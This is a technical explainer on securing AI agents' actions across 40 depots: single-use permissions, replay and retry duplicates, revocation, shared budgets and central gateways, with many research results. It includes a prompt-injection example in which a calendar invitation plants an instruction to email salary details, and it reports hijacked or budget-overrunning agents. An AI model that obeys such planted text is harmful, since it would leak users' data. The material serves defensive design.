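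Short windows reduce the damage from replays but do not guarantee single use. Vouchsafe relies on short lifetimes and explicit cancellation, and Kuri accepts that an attacker can replay a token while it is valid. Rescorla suggests a window of about ten seconds for internet clients, to allow for clock errors and delays. He warns that an attacker could fit billions of replays into that window if nothing else stopped them.

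The remaining option is to make repeated actions idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting a reorder level to 40 is already idempotent. Ordering brake pads isn't, but the supplier can make it so if the depot attaches a key to the order, derived from the permission's nonce. If the supplier receives the same key again, it returns the first result and ships nothing more. This works even if Lyon and Turin are cut off from each other, as long as both can reach the supplier, because the supplier keeps the record of used keys.

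The table compares these options for the depot company at its peak rate.

| Remedy | Added delay | Memory, 300-second window unless stated | When a depot loses its connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared store | A round trip for every action | 19.2 MB in one place | The depot can't accept single-use permissions |
| Home depot for each nonce | A round trip for about 39 in 40 actions | 480 KB per depot | The depot can accept about 1 in 40 |
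| Token names one depot | None | 480 KB per depot | The named depot carries on |
| Counter at the named depot | None, but requests must arrive in order | 800 bytes for 100 agents | The named depot carries on |
| 30-second window, nothing shared | None | 48 KB per depot | Each depot may accept the same permission once, as it could when connected |
| Supplier recognises repeats | None at the depot | At the supplier, for as long as repeats could arrive | Orders wait if the depot can't reach the supplier |

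For most purchases, the company should name the depot in the token and also send the supplier a key. The manager, the agent and the server are usually at the same depot anyway. A shared store is better for the few permissions that have to work anywhere.

### Surviving a restart with limited memory

Even a single depot can lose its memory in a crash or run out of space under heavy traffic. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the Proof-Carrying Message protocol, which handles both problems. The protocol lets one agent send another a claim with evidence, for example that a person approved a refund. A signing service outside the agents' control adds the time and a nonce to each message and signs it.

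The receiver keeps a list of recent nonces and their timestamps for each sender, up to 4,096 by default. It also keeps a "floor" for each sender, a time at or before which it refuses that sender's messages. When a message arrives, the receiver follows these steps:

1. Refuse the message if its timestamp is more than 300 seconds from the receiver's clock, or earlier than the moment the receiver's current memory began.
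2. Refuse it if its timestamp is at or below the sender's floor.
3. Refuse it if its nonce is already in the list.
4. Otherwise, record the nonce and timestamp, and remove entries from the front of the list that are more than 300 seconds old.
5. If the list is still too long, remove the entry that arrived first and raise the floor to its timestamp, unless the floor is already higher.

Removing an entry never makes a replay possible. The receiver still refuses any later copy, at step 1 if it removed the entry because of its age, or at step 2 if it removed the entry to save space. However, a busy sender's legitimate messages may fall below the floor and be refused if they are delayed. This can happen only if the sender averages more than about 13.7 messages a second over the window. The depot company's agents average one action every two seconds at peak, or about 150 in 300 seconds, so they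 would rarely reach the limit.

The sender's identity here includes the signing service's key as well as the agent's name. With the name alone, one agent's traffic could raise the floor for a different agent that has the same name at another service. A message addressed to a different receiver doesn't use up its nonce.

After a restart without saved data, the list is empty, but step 1 refuses everything signed before the restart, so honest senders have to get a new signature. That is easy if the signing service runs at the depot, but impossible during an outage if it runs only at head office. Rescorla's more cautious rule for TLS is that a restarted server should refuse all early data until its recording window no longer includes any time before the restart.

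Ghosh proves that a receiver accepts each message at most once, provided that no message's timestamp is ahead of the receiver's clock when the message first arrives. Suppose the signing service's clock is five seconds fast. A depot receives a message at 14:10:00 stamped 14:10:05, accepts it, and restarts at 14:10:02. The stamp is later than the restart, so the depot would accept the message again. The depot would prevent this if it waited a few seconds longer than the largest expected clock error before accepting anything.

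The proof also assumes that all copies of a receiver share one memory. Ghosh acknowledges that in the reference software each process has its own memory. An operator who runs several copies therefore has to send all of one sender's messages to the same copy, which in effect gives each sender a home node.

In a test with 926 messages, 712 contained lies, of 16 kinds, and PCM accepted ten of those 712. Each of the ten was a new message rather than a replay, and in each the sender cited a software test that had passed earlier but failed after the code changed. A nonce shows only that a message is new, so it doesn't catch facts that are out of date.

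### The same action under a new identifier

All the nonce checks above can miss a repeated action even when there is no attacker, because an agent can request the same action again and receive a new token. The DPoP standard recommends a new proof for every retry, so a retried request arrives with an identifier that the server has never recorded.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example of what they call semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. A person approves a $500 transfer. The agent gets a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the message confirming it gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a second token and sends another $500. Each token was used once, but the person approved only one transfer.

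One experiment measured how often agents propose an action again when its outcome is uncertain. It tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and deletions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. Running every combination three times gave 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| What happened after the first action | Share of runs with an equivalent action proposed again |
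|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58.0% |
| The request timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24.0% |

The rate for each family was between 36% and 44%, so the result isn't specific to one model. A system that tracked only token identifiers refused every reused token but issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeats.

The experiment deliberately made every outcome uncertain, so 39.8% isn't the rate at which agents repeat actions in ordinary work. But if only one in 10,000 of the depot company's 43.2 million daily actions ended uncertainly, and agents repeated those at this rate, there would still be about 1,700 repeats a day. Many of these would be sensible, since a timed-out order may never have reached the supplier and the manager might want a retry. The system therefore has to allow the retry while preventing a second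 purchase.

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to stop a permission from being used twice. The first, CapLease, creates a permanent record of each approval, listing who gave it, the operation with all its details, what it affects, the particular confirmation and the number of permitted uses. The database allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record, with no extra uses.

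Each permitted use passes through three states. In the depot example, the manager's click creates a record marked "issued". Before sending the order, the server changes the record to "prepared" in one atomic step, so if several agents try to use the permission at once, only one succeeds. This step also creates a key for the supplier. When the supplier returns a receipt with the same key, the server marks the record "committed".

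If the server crashes while the record is marked "prepared", the order may or may not have been sent. After restarting, the server sends the order again with the same key. If the supplier has already processed the order, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise, it processes the order now. If an agent delegates the order to another agent, the grant reserves uses from the original record, so the two agents can't both claim them.

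The second remedy, Server Ledger, keeps the same records and uses the same three states as CapLease. CapLease gives the program that carries out the action a signed copy of the permission's terms, while Server Ledger gives it only a reference, and the program sends each step to the server for validation. Both prevented all the repeats in the experiment, so the protection comes from the permanent record rather than the token's format.

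Xu and colleagues compared their remedies with four published defences in 282 test workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard reduced unauthorized first actions to between 1.1% and 11.0%, but allowed every repeat. SUDP, which issues single-use grants, stopped all reuse of the same grant but did not stop any repeats made under a new grant. These systems mainly decide whether an action is allowed, so the result reflects a missing function more than a failure at their main task. CapLease, when tested without a separate permission check, had the opposite weakness and let every unauthorized first action through.

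In more demanding tests, the researchers killed and restarted the software 12,000 times, at twelve different points in the process. They found duplicate effects only when the receiving service ignored the key. In 7,896 further tests with permissions for one, two, five or ten uses, no permission was used more often than its limit allowed. The full allowance could be used in all 1,128 legitimate cases, so the system wasn't preventing overuse by refusing everything.

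CapLease also has to recognise the same action when an agent describes it differently. In a test, it missed 13.9% of pairs of equivalent descriptions without rules written for each tool. With those rules, it missed 0.9% and never treated two different actions as the same. Clear refusals also help agents. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 at first, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they could use the stated reason to make a new plan.

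The three steps took 0.92 ms on average, and the system handled 4,650 operations a second, more than twice the depot company's peak. The tests used SQLite, a database that normally runs on the same machine as the program, so a depot that consulted a ledger at head office would also have to wait for the network.

Both remedies depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. With correct descriptions, none of 9,584 security tests led to an unsafe action, but 97.1% did when the researchers wrongly labelled tools that change things as read-only. The software also has to treat two clicks as one confirmation if the manager clicks again because the page is slow, but create a new confirmation if they really want a second identical order.

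Neither remedy solves the problem of separated depots, because each record still needs one authoritative copy. For an order that the manager confirms at the depot, that copy can be on the depot's own server, where it works offline. But the server must never lose committed records. If a technician restores last night's backup, the permissions used since that backup look unused. The server should then refuse every permission issued before the restore, as PCM does after a restart, and ask the manager to reconfirm any order that is still needed.

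The supplier's cooperation is harder to arrange. If the supplier doesn't recognise keys, the depot should check whether an uncertain order went through before sending it again. If the supplier's system offers no way to check, someone at the depot has to phone the supplier or choose between risking a duplicate and risking a missing delivery.

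## Revoking permissions and enforcing shared limits

Suppose head office discovers that someone has hijacked a buying agent at the Lyon depot, and cancels the agent's permission. The agent's token is still correctly signed, unexpired and within its limits, so any depot that checks it offline will keep accepting it until the token expires or the depot receives notice of the cancellation.

### Four ways to cancel a permission

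The simplest way to revoke a permission is to issue tokens that expire quickly and stop renewing them. This requires no messages to the nodes, but the agent keeps its permission until the current token expires. Tokens for Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software teams, generally last an hour. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide warns that Azure DevOps could therefore take up to an hour to react when someone deletes a user's account.

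The issuer can also publish a list of cancelled tokens. Legant, a system that issues permissions to agents, signs such a list, and each node downloads it on a timer, every ten seconds in Legant's example, and checks tokens against the copy in its memory. Each new list has a higher version number, and nodes reject older versions, so an attacker can't revive a cancelled token by sending a node an old list. Tokens are removed from the list when they expire, which keeps it short. If the depot company cancelled 100 tokens an hour and none lasted longer than 24 hours, the list would have at most 2,400 entries.

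Alternatively, the issuer can push each cancellation to the nodes as soon as it happens, as Microsoft's Entra sign-in service does. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide lists near real time as the goal, with delays of up to 15 minutes possible. This approach lets tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Applications then renew their tokens less often, but security depends on the cancellation message arriving. If the message were lost and an agent acted every two seconds, a 28-hour token would allow up to 50,400 more actions, compared with 2,700 for a 90-minute token.

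Finally, a node can check the token with the issuer before every action. The cancellation then takes effect at the next action, but the check is no longer local. In Legant's version, the node blocks the action if it can't reach the issuer's database, so work stops at a depot that loses its connection.

### How much an agent can do after a cancellation

The number of actions an agent can still take is at most

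r × min(L, d),

where r is the number of actions per second, L is the token's remaining lifetime and d is the time until the node receives the cancellation. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), the limits for expiry and for pushed updates appear separately. A token that can end either way is subject to whichever comes first.

The table applies this to an agent that acts every two seconds and has just received a 10-minute token.

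| Situation | Actions per second | Time | Further actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | 0.5 | 600 s | 300 |
| Update after 60 seconds | 0.5 | 60 s | 30 |
| Depot offline, nobody renews the token | 0.5 | 600 s | 300 |
| Depot offline for four hours, its server renews the token | 0.5 | 14,400 s | 7,200 |
| Stolen token used at all 40 depots, expiry only | 20 | 600 s | 12,000 |
| Stolen token used at all 40 depots, update after 60 seconds | 20 | 60 s | 1,200 |

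Short token lifetimes do not protect an offline depot if its server can issue new tokens from a 24-hour token of its own. The server will keep renewing the hijacked agent's permission until the connection returns or the 24 hours are up. The depot manager should therefore be able to cancel an agent's permission directly on the server.

The figures for the stolen token hold only if the thief works at the agent's normal pace at each depot. A thief could go much faster, so each node should also limit how often it accepts the same token. If the token names one depot, the other 39 refuse it and the total falls back to 300.

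Parakhin prefers to limit a token by number of actions instead of by time. After n actions, the agent has to ask the issuer for another token, which the issuer refuses if someone has cancelled the permission. The agent can therefore take at most n more actions after a cancellation, however fast it works. In a simulated system where an agent took 100 actions per time step, 6,000 unauthorised actions went through with a token that lasted 60 steps, 500 with a pushed update that took five steps, and 50 with a token limited to 50 actions.

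Those results follow directly from the formulas, because the simulated agent acted at a constant rate. In a slower scenario with ten banking agents, the action limit allowed slightly more unauthorised actions than expiry, averaging 32.3 against 29.9, and pushed updates allowed the fewest, at 14.9. A limit of 50 would also suit the depots badly, because an agent acting every two seconds would have to contact the issuer again after 100 seconds, so an offline depot would soon stop. Parakhin also concedes that an attacker could use the remaining actions for whatever does the most harm.

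### Whether a cancellation has taken effect

A pushed cancellation can fail without the issuer noticing. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested two receivers, each forwarding cancellations to four servers that checked tool calls. When they blocked the connection between one receiver and its servers, the receiver still acknowledged and stored the cancellation, so the issuer saw no problem. But its four servers accepted all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in the whole test, and those calls changed real files and database rows.

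This happened in all 30 rounds. The 49.8% reflects how the researchers divided the calls between servers, so it doesn't estimate how often cancellations fail in practice. In another test, where an AI agent chose its own calls, 344 calls went through after the cancellation when the update was blocked, and 145 of them changed something. When the update was delivered, the servers refused all 31 later calls.

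Liu and colleagues count a cancellation as complete only when every server on a fixed list has confirmed that it enforces the change and separate monitoring has found no later effects during a set period. Head office should likewise track how many of the 40 depots have confirmed a cancellation. If two haven't, it should assume the token still works at those two until it expires.

Delegation also complicates revocation. If head office cancels the ordering agent's permission, the buying agent should lose any permission it received from that agent. A depot can enforce this by checking every grant in the token's chain against the revocation list. But the buying agent may also have a valid permission from another manager, so *VERA* (2026) requires a system to cancel the individual grant and cut off only the agents that have no other valid chain. The issuer may also have no record of tokens that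 agents narrowed offline. Parakhin quotes *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), which calls revocation across such chains "largely unsolved".

The exposure formula also leaves out work that a node accepted before the cancellation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a queued job or a reservation held by a remote service can turn into a purchase after the agent has stopped. In the paper's scripted tests, neither telling the agent to stop nor cancelling its permission only at the issuer prevented an action that was already scheduled, but a block at the service that would carry out the action did. The depot company would need the supplier to reject new orders under the cancelled permission, and would have to cancel any accepted orders separately.

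### Refusing or allowing actions when the data is stale

A node that downloads a revocation list can check how old its copy is. When the copy gets too old, the node can refuse actions (failing closed) or allow them (failing open). Legant allows them by default until the token expires. An operator can configure it to refuse them once the list passes a chosen age, which is 30 seconds in Legant's example.

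Someone who can cut the depot's connection can exploit either policy. If the depot allows actions while offline, a thief can cut the line to keep using a cancelled token. If it refuses them, anyone who cuts the line can stop all its agents. It's therefore better to set the policy separately for each kind of action, by comparing the harm a hijacked agent could do with the harm done by refusing a legitimate one.

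| Action at the depot | When the data is stale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels | Allow | It does little harm, and most other work depends on it |
| Withdraw an order not yet sent | Allow | The manager can place the order again |
| Order from the usual supplier | Allow up to a fixed total | The depot can return parts, but customers can't wait long for them |
| Pay a new bank account | Refuse | The money is hard to recover, and the payment can usually wait |
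| Send customer records outside the company | Refuse | Nobody can reliably get them back |
| Give another agent new permissions | Refuse | It could spread authority that head office has already cancelled |

Parakhin also matches the method to the action, recommending pushed updates for financial operations and expiry for bulk updates to customer records. Pushed updates make sense for payments while the network works, but the company still needs a rule for when the network fails.

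### Limits that several depots share

The "fixed total" in the table is hard to enforce locally. Suppose the company lets its 40 depots spend a combined $10,000 a day with an American supplier. If each depot enforces that limit using only its own records, together they can spend 40 × $10,000 = $400,000 a day.

Copying the running total between depots doesn't solve the problem, because two disconnected depots can both spend the last of the money, just as they can both accept a single-use permission. Zhu and Wang's second paper, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), adds that the combined record may later show a balance of zero, which hides the overspending.

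The same thing can happen on one machine. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public reports about software projects, including 11 in which several agents drew on one budget at the same time. When Khan reproduced the fault, a version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while properly locked versions never did. A lock lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Locking is easy inside one program, but 40 depots would need a network to share a lock.

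A central gateway can keep one total for everyone, but a depot that has to spend while offline needs money reserved for it. Splitting the $10,000 limit equally gives each depot $250 and keeps total spending within the limit even if the network fails. But every depot would have to refuse a $560 order of brake pads, even if nobody had spent anything yet. Lyon might also run out by nine while Turin's money sat unused all day.

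The idea of setting money aside in this way came from banking by way of databases. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil addressed long-running transactions. Databases usually locked a whole record during a transaction, so one slow transaction could make a company's entire bank balance unavailable. O'Neil proposed locking only the amount the transaction needed.

For example, if an account contains $10,000 and two unfinished transactions have reserved $3,000 and $2,000, the final balance could be anywhere from $5,000 to $10,000. The database therefore accepts a new reservation of up to $5,000. It refuses one for $6,000, although there would be enough money if either earlier transaction were cancelled. One of O'Neil's examples is a company doing business across several continents over unreliable communication lines. If a line fails during a transaction, only the money reserved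 for that transaction is stuck.

Later researchers used escrow to divide a quantity among separate copies of a database, as *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) explains. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a "bounded counter" that also lets the copies transfer their shares. Applied to the depots, each one calculates

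money left = starting share + money received − money given away − money spent.

This lets depots rebalance their shares. Lyon needs $560 and has $250, so Turin gives it $200 and Porto gives it $110. After Lyon places the order, it has nothing left, while Turin has $50 and Porto has $140. The overall limit hasn't changed, and no depot needed to know the company's total spending. But transfers require a connection, so they have to happen before an outage. The company should give larger shares to depots that buy a lot or often go offline. Well-connected depots can start with less and ask for more when they need it.

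A transfer must also be safe if a message is lost, so Turin has to deduct the $200 before Lyon can add it. If the message disappears, neither depot can spend the money until they establish what happened. This is inconvenient, but it keeps them from exceeding their shared limit.

Payments need similar care. In Zhu and Wang's example, two agents each get one unit of a budget for two paid actions. One agent spends its unit. The other sends a payment but gets no reply, so the system assumes the payment failed and returns the unit to the budget. The first agent spends that unit too, and then the delayed payment goes through, so the agents have taken three paid actions on a budget for two. No waiting time is long enough to rule this out. The money has to stay reserved until the receiving service confirms that the payment succeeded, or that it didn't happen and no longer can. If the service can't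 confirm either, the company has to write off that part of the budget.

A fixed share also limits the damage an agent can do when its permission is revoked late. A hijacked agent at an offline depot might attempt 7,200 actions in four hours, but it couldn't spend more than what remained of the depot's share.

### Harm from several permitted actions

Budgets work for money because the amounts add up, but information is different. An agent may need permission both to read confidential files and to send email, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the two together let it leak a file. A node could record that the agent has read a confidential file and then refuse its emails to outside addresses. But if the agent in Lyon passes a summary to an agent in Turin, the Turin server has no record that the summary came from a confidential file unless a warning label travels with the text.

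Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that check an agent's earlier actions. VIGIL checks the order of tool calls and how values move between them, and GAAP keeps a history of what agents have disclosed across tasks. Such systems can connect only the calls they observe. Another system, Bounded Agents, rejects forbidden combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes that decisions happen one at a time, which isn't the case when forty depots decide independently.

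Pieces of information that aren't confidential on their own can sometimes reveal something confidential when combined. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts to infer relationships that none of them reveals alone. At a depot, an agent could combine the staff rota, the delivery times and the alarm company's maintenance schedule to work out when the building is empty and unprotected. A quota on records wouldn't prevent this, because three records could be enough.

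Surapani and colleagues used 89 sources to assess ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. One requirement was a limit, set by an agent's task, on its cumulative use of information. No mechanism they examined provided one. They rated two families, which track where information came from or where it may go, as partly meeting the requirement, and the other eight as not meeting it. They note that this finding covers only the sources they reviewed, so a suitable mechanism may exist elsewhere. The systems that Zhou and Zhang describe come closer, but someone has to write rules for them about sequences, sources or budgets, and nobody is likely to write a rule about combining staff rotas and alarm maintenance before the combination has caused trouble.

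## Running a central gateway

A central gateway receives the actions of all 40 depots, so it can do jobs that are hard for separate depots, such as keeping one list of used and cancelled permissions and one running total for a shared budget. It could also refuse an email from Turin because of a file that an agent in Lyon read an hour earlier, but only if it stores a history of actions. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, criticises existing gateways for inspecting each call without such a history.

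### One order through the gateway

Suppose the buying agent in Lyon wants to order brake pads for €560. Its software sends the request to the gateway at head office, which takes these steps:

1. It identifies the agent by verifying its key and its permission token, which also links the request to the manager.
2. It checks the order against the company's rules, the list of cancelled permissions and the remaining budget.
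3. It records the decision.
4. If the answer is "allow", it fetches the company's password for the supplier's ordering system and adds it to the request.
5. It sends the order and waits for the reply.
6. It records the result and passes it to the agent, without the password.

The gateway should finish step 3 before starting step 5, because otherwise a crash could leave the company with an order and no record of who authorized it. If the gateway crashes during step 5, the record contains a decision but no result, and the gateway has to check with the supplier whether it received the order.

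Identifying an agent can involve checking its tools as well as its key. Zhou gives the example of an agent that has a certificate for writing and testing code and later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary certificate would stay valid after this change. Zhou's certificates contain a hash of the agent's tool list, so adding a tool changes the hash, and the verifier refuses access until someone reauthorizes the agent. Verification takes 0.097 ms.

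### Why the gateway holds the credentials

If the agent's software had the supplier's password, it could place orders without going through the gateway. The gateway would not check or record those orders, and its log would not show that any were missing.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal keeps model vendors' credentials away from the software that calls AI models. Each developer or application has only an internal credential. The gateway checks whether the caller may use the model, then obtains the vendor's credential, which it never passes back to the caller. When applications hold vendors' credentials themselves, copies spread through the company, and nobody can reliably trace a call to the person who authorized it.

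*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba Cloud's gateway for tool calls, which identifies the caller and then attaches whatever credential the tool requires. Some tools don't authenticate callers, so the gateway does all the checking for them. This works only if the network blocks every other route to those tools.

Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter arrangement called SUDP. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it. The agent never gets a credential it could use for something else.

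When the gateway holds the credentials, all 4,000 agents appear in the supplier's records as one customer account, so those records don't show which agent placed an order. The gateway should therefore attach a reference number to each order so that an investigator can match the supplier's records with the company's.

### Six places for a check

A gateway is one of six places for a policy check that Surapani and colleagues compare.

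| Place | Information available | What it can enforce | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Refusal of plainly forbidden proposals | Calls that reach a tool by another route |
| In the software that runs the agents | The task, earlier steps and delegations | Rules about the task and the sequence of steps | Agents that run on different software |
| In a wrapper around the tool | The tool and its exact arguments | Limits on amounts or recipients | Earlier steps and hidden side effects |
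| At a gateway or tool server | The operation, its target and the token's contents | The same rules for every agent that uses it | The task, and any untrusted text behind the call |
| In the sandbox or operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Limits on what a program can reach | Whether an email or order fits the task |
| At the service that owns the data | The operation, the data and the credential | Rules on its own data, whatever the route | The person and agents behind the credential |

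Moving checks from near the model to near the data makes them harder for an agent to bypass but gives them less information about the task.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant reads the calendar, then tries to fetch the salary record and send the email. A check in the software that runs the agents blocks both actions, because the user granted access only to the calendar and the instruction came from untrusted text. The check doesn't need to recognise that text as malicious. It records the matching rule and the source of the text, then shows the refusal to the user, who can confirm it or allow the action once.

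A gateway in front of the email service would receive a valid token and an outside address. Without more information about the task, it would have to allow this email or refuse all email to outside addresses. But if a second agent contacted the email service directly, only a check at the service would be sure to stop it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several of these checks together.

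Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested whether one set of rules gives the same decisions when applied in different places. Shaw's system, Oathpost, can check a tool call in a wrapper around the tool, at a gateway for MCP tools, in a network proxy, or in a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before each call. All four consult the same decision service. In 1,865 comparisons with the wrapper, the other three gave the same decisions for the same reasons. In five further cases, a defect kept the hook from consulting the service.

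Those comparisons cover only the cases that each place could pass on in full. The gateway couldn't do so for 1,195 of the 1,540 test cases. The test's setup caused 878 of these failures, and the gateway's design caused the other 317. For example, the gateway had no way to report when a caller's credential would expire.

A rule may not be applied if a call lacks the information the rule checks. If a call reached Oathpost's decision service without a destination, the service skipped any rule about destinations and allowed the call. The depot company could restrict deliveries to its own 40 addresses and still get no protection if the gateway didn't pass on the address. Such a rule should refuse any request that lacks the information the rule needs.

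### How much a small broker can prove

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system meets their standard only if the agent still can't exceed the authority it was given. They derive eight requirements from this, including that authority can only narrow, that a stolen token is useless to another program, and that software outside the model makes each decision.

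Dantuluri and Sundi compared four systems with these eight requirements. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular software libraries for building agents, met none of them by default. MCP's authorization rules fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met five. They also compared nine identity and delegation standards, including macaroons and Biscuit, and found that none covered all eight.

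Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent. For the other three, they read the code or the specification, so those results depend on their interpretation. None of the three libraries claims to be an authorization system, and the finding is best read as a warning that developers have to add one. They also cite a measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

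Their own solution is a broker, a gateway of about 160 lines of Python between agents and tools. An agent that wants to delegate has to ask the broker for a new, short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is tied to the receiving agent. This is less flexible than the offline tokens described earlier, but it gives the broker a record of every grant. At each tool call, the broker verifies the token, checks that it hasn't been cancelled, confirms that the right agent is presenting it, applies its limits and logs the delegation chain.

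| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Misused authority, a stolen token, extra permissions gained by injection, and a hijacked second agent | All four attacks worked on a system without the broker, and none worked with it |
| 11 attacks on the broker's design, such as removing a limit or using a cancelled token | The broker stopped all 11 |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | The broker accepted none |
| 2,000 random scenarios with a hijacked second agent | The agent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 without the broker |
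| Time per decision | 0.0026 ms on a laptop |

These results show only that the code enforces its own rules. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote the comparison system to have none of the protections, so it was bound to fail. Random tokens fail against any sound authentication code. The invented environment contained 8,100 actions, and the scenarios granted an average of 1.5. The tests involved no AI model, so they can't show how much harm a manipulated agent would do within its permissions or how many useful tasks the broker would block.

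One further attack succeeded, in which the broker accepted a stolen token because the attacker could also pass as the agent that owned it. The broker is therefore only as reliable as the system that identifies the agents.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. The survey is stronger evidence than the broker tests, because anyone can check it against public software and specifications.

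### Delay and capacity

PayPal tested its gateway with a simulated AI model that always replied after 110 ms. The gateway added a median of 4 ms, and no more than 11 ms for 99% of requests. These figures exclude the time spent processing the response, and the gateway had already cached the one credential that all the simulated users shared.

The tool gateway in *Cartograph* (2026) added about 5 ms per call in ten trials. That was only 0.8% of the total time, partly because each call started a new server program, which took more than 600 ms with or without the gateway.

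Shaw's times are longer because each check queried two policy engines and wrote an audit record to a database before returning a result. The median time was 39.5 ms for the wrapper, 43.9 ms for the hook, 54.7 ms for the proxy and 91.8 ms for the gateway. Everything ran on one laptop, so a depot would also have to allow for the network round trip to head office. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) suggests placing a gateway close to the agents to reduce this delay.

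Asking an AI model to judge each call takes far longer. In *Governed MCP* (2026), one judgement took about 358 ms, which limited the gateway to 2.8 calls a second. In another test, with full descriptions of the actions, the average was about 2.6 seconds.

| Source | What the gateway did | Added time per call | Time added to 300 calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasidharan and colleagues | Checked access and attached a credential | 4 ms | 1.2 s |
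| *Cartograph* | Forwarded a tool call | 5 ms | 1.5 s |
| Shaw | Consulted two policy engines and wrote an audit record | 91.8 ms | 27.5 s |
| *Governed MCP* | Had an AI model judge the call | 358 ms | 107 s |

At the depot company's peak, each agent acts about once every two seconds, so even a delay of 91.8 ms adds less than 5% to the time each action takes. But a program that makes 300 calls in a row would take almost half a minute longer.

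Capacity isn't a problem for ordinary checks. PayPal's gateway handled 2,257 requests a second on two small servers with no failures, which is more than the depot company's peak of 2,000. But if an AI model judged every action at that peak, taking 358 ms each, the company would need about 716 copies of the model running at once. If only 1% of actions needed the model, eight would be enough. The company should use fixed rules for routine orders and the model only for unusual ones.

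### What an outage costs

A service with 99.9% uptime can be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. At 500 actions a second, that affects 43.2 × 60 × 500 = 1,296,000 actions. The company must either stop them or let them run without a check or a central record.

A gateway usually depends on other services. If it needs separate services for identity, policy and logging, and the gateway and each service are independently down 0.1% of the time, their combined uptime is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%.

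| Arrangement | Outage in 30 days | Actions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Four services at 99.9%, all of them necessary | 172.5 minutes | 5.2 million |
| One gateway at 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1.3 million |
| One gateway at 99.999% | 26 seconds | 13,000 |
| Two independent gateways at 99.9%, either one sufficient | 2.6 seconds | 1,300 |

The last row is optimistic because two gateways are rarely independent. They usually share the same rules and software, so one bad update can stop both. PayPal reports 99.999% availability and runs its gateway in several regions. It also tests new spending rules on real traffic without enforcing them, so that a mistake in a rule doesn't cut off the whole company. A depot that loses its own network connection still can't reach the gateway, so it needs one of the mixed designs discussed later.

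If the gateway holds the credentials, agents can't order anything while it is down. The company can choose how to handle requests only when the gateway is running but a service it relies on has failed. PayPal's gateway rejects requests when it can't check access, but keeps processing them when the service that collects performance statistics fails. If it can't load new rules, it keeps using the last valid ones. When Oathpost can't get a decision, by default it lets the action proceed and raises an alert, so an operator who wants it to refuse the action must change that setting.

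The depot company should treat its audit record as PayPal treats access checks, and refuse any order that it can't record.

### What deployed gateways record

PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 AI models. It records the caller, the model, the amount of text processed and the cost for every request, including requests that it refused or that broke off. An earlier version queued these records in memory and lost some without warning when the queue filled up, the program shut down or a caller disconnected. Sasidharan and colleagues moved the record-keeping to the proxy that handles the traffic, but a crash can still lose entries that the proxy hasn't yet written out. If the depot company's gateway wrote its entries every three seconds, a crash could lose 1,500 of them at the average rate.

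PayPal's log covers calls to models but not the actions that follow. The gateway reports which tools a model requested, but a separate system controls access to tools. PayPal plans to route tool calls through the same gateway. For now, if a model requests an edit to a file on a developer's laptop, the gateway handles the request but not the edit.

At Alibaba Cloud, the tool calls themselves pass through the gateway. It has run for eight months in five regions and handled about 10,000 kinds of operation from 315 of the company's products. It also controls which tools each user can find, so an agent doesn't receive descriptions of tools that its user isn't allowed to call.

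Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, gives each agent a role with its own permissions. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon checks every call against those permissions and keeps the audit log. Each log entry shows the role that made the call but not the person who asked for it. If several depot managers shared one agent, an auditor would need another record to tell their requests apart.

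A central gateway misses more of what agents do when they run on a user's own machine. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that these agents can change files, start programs and open connections without going through the gateway.

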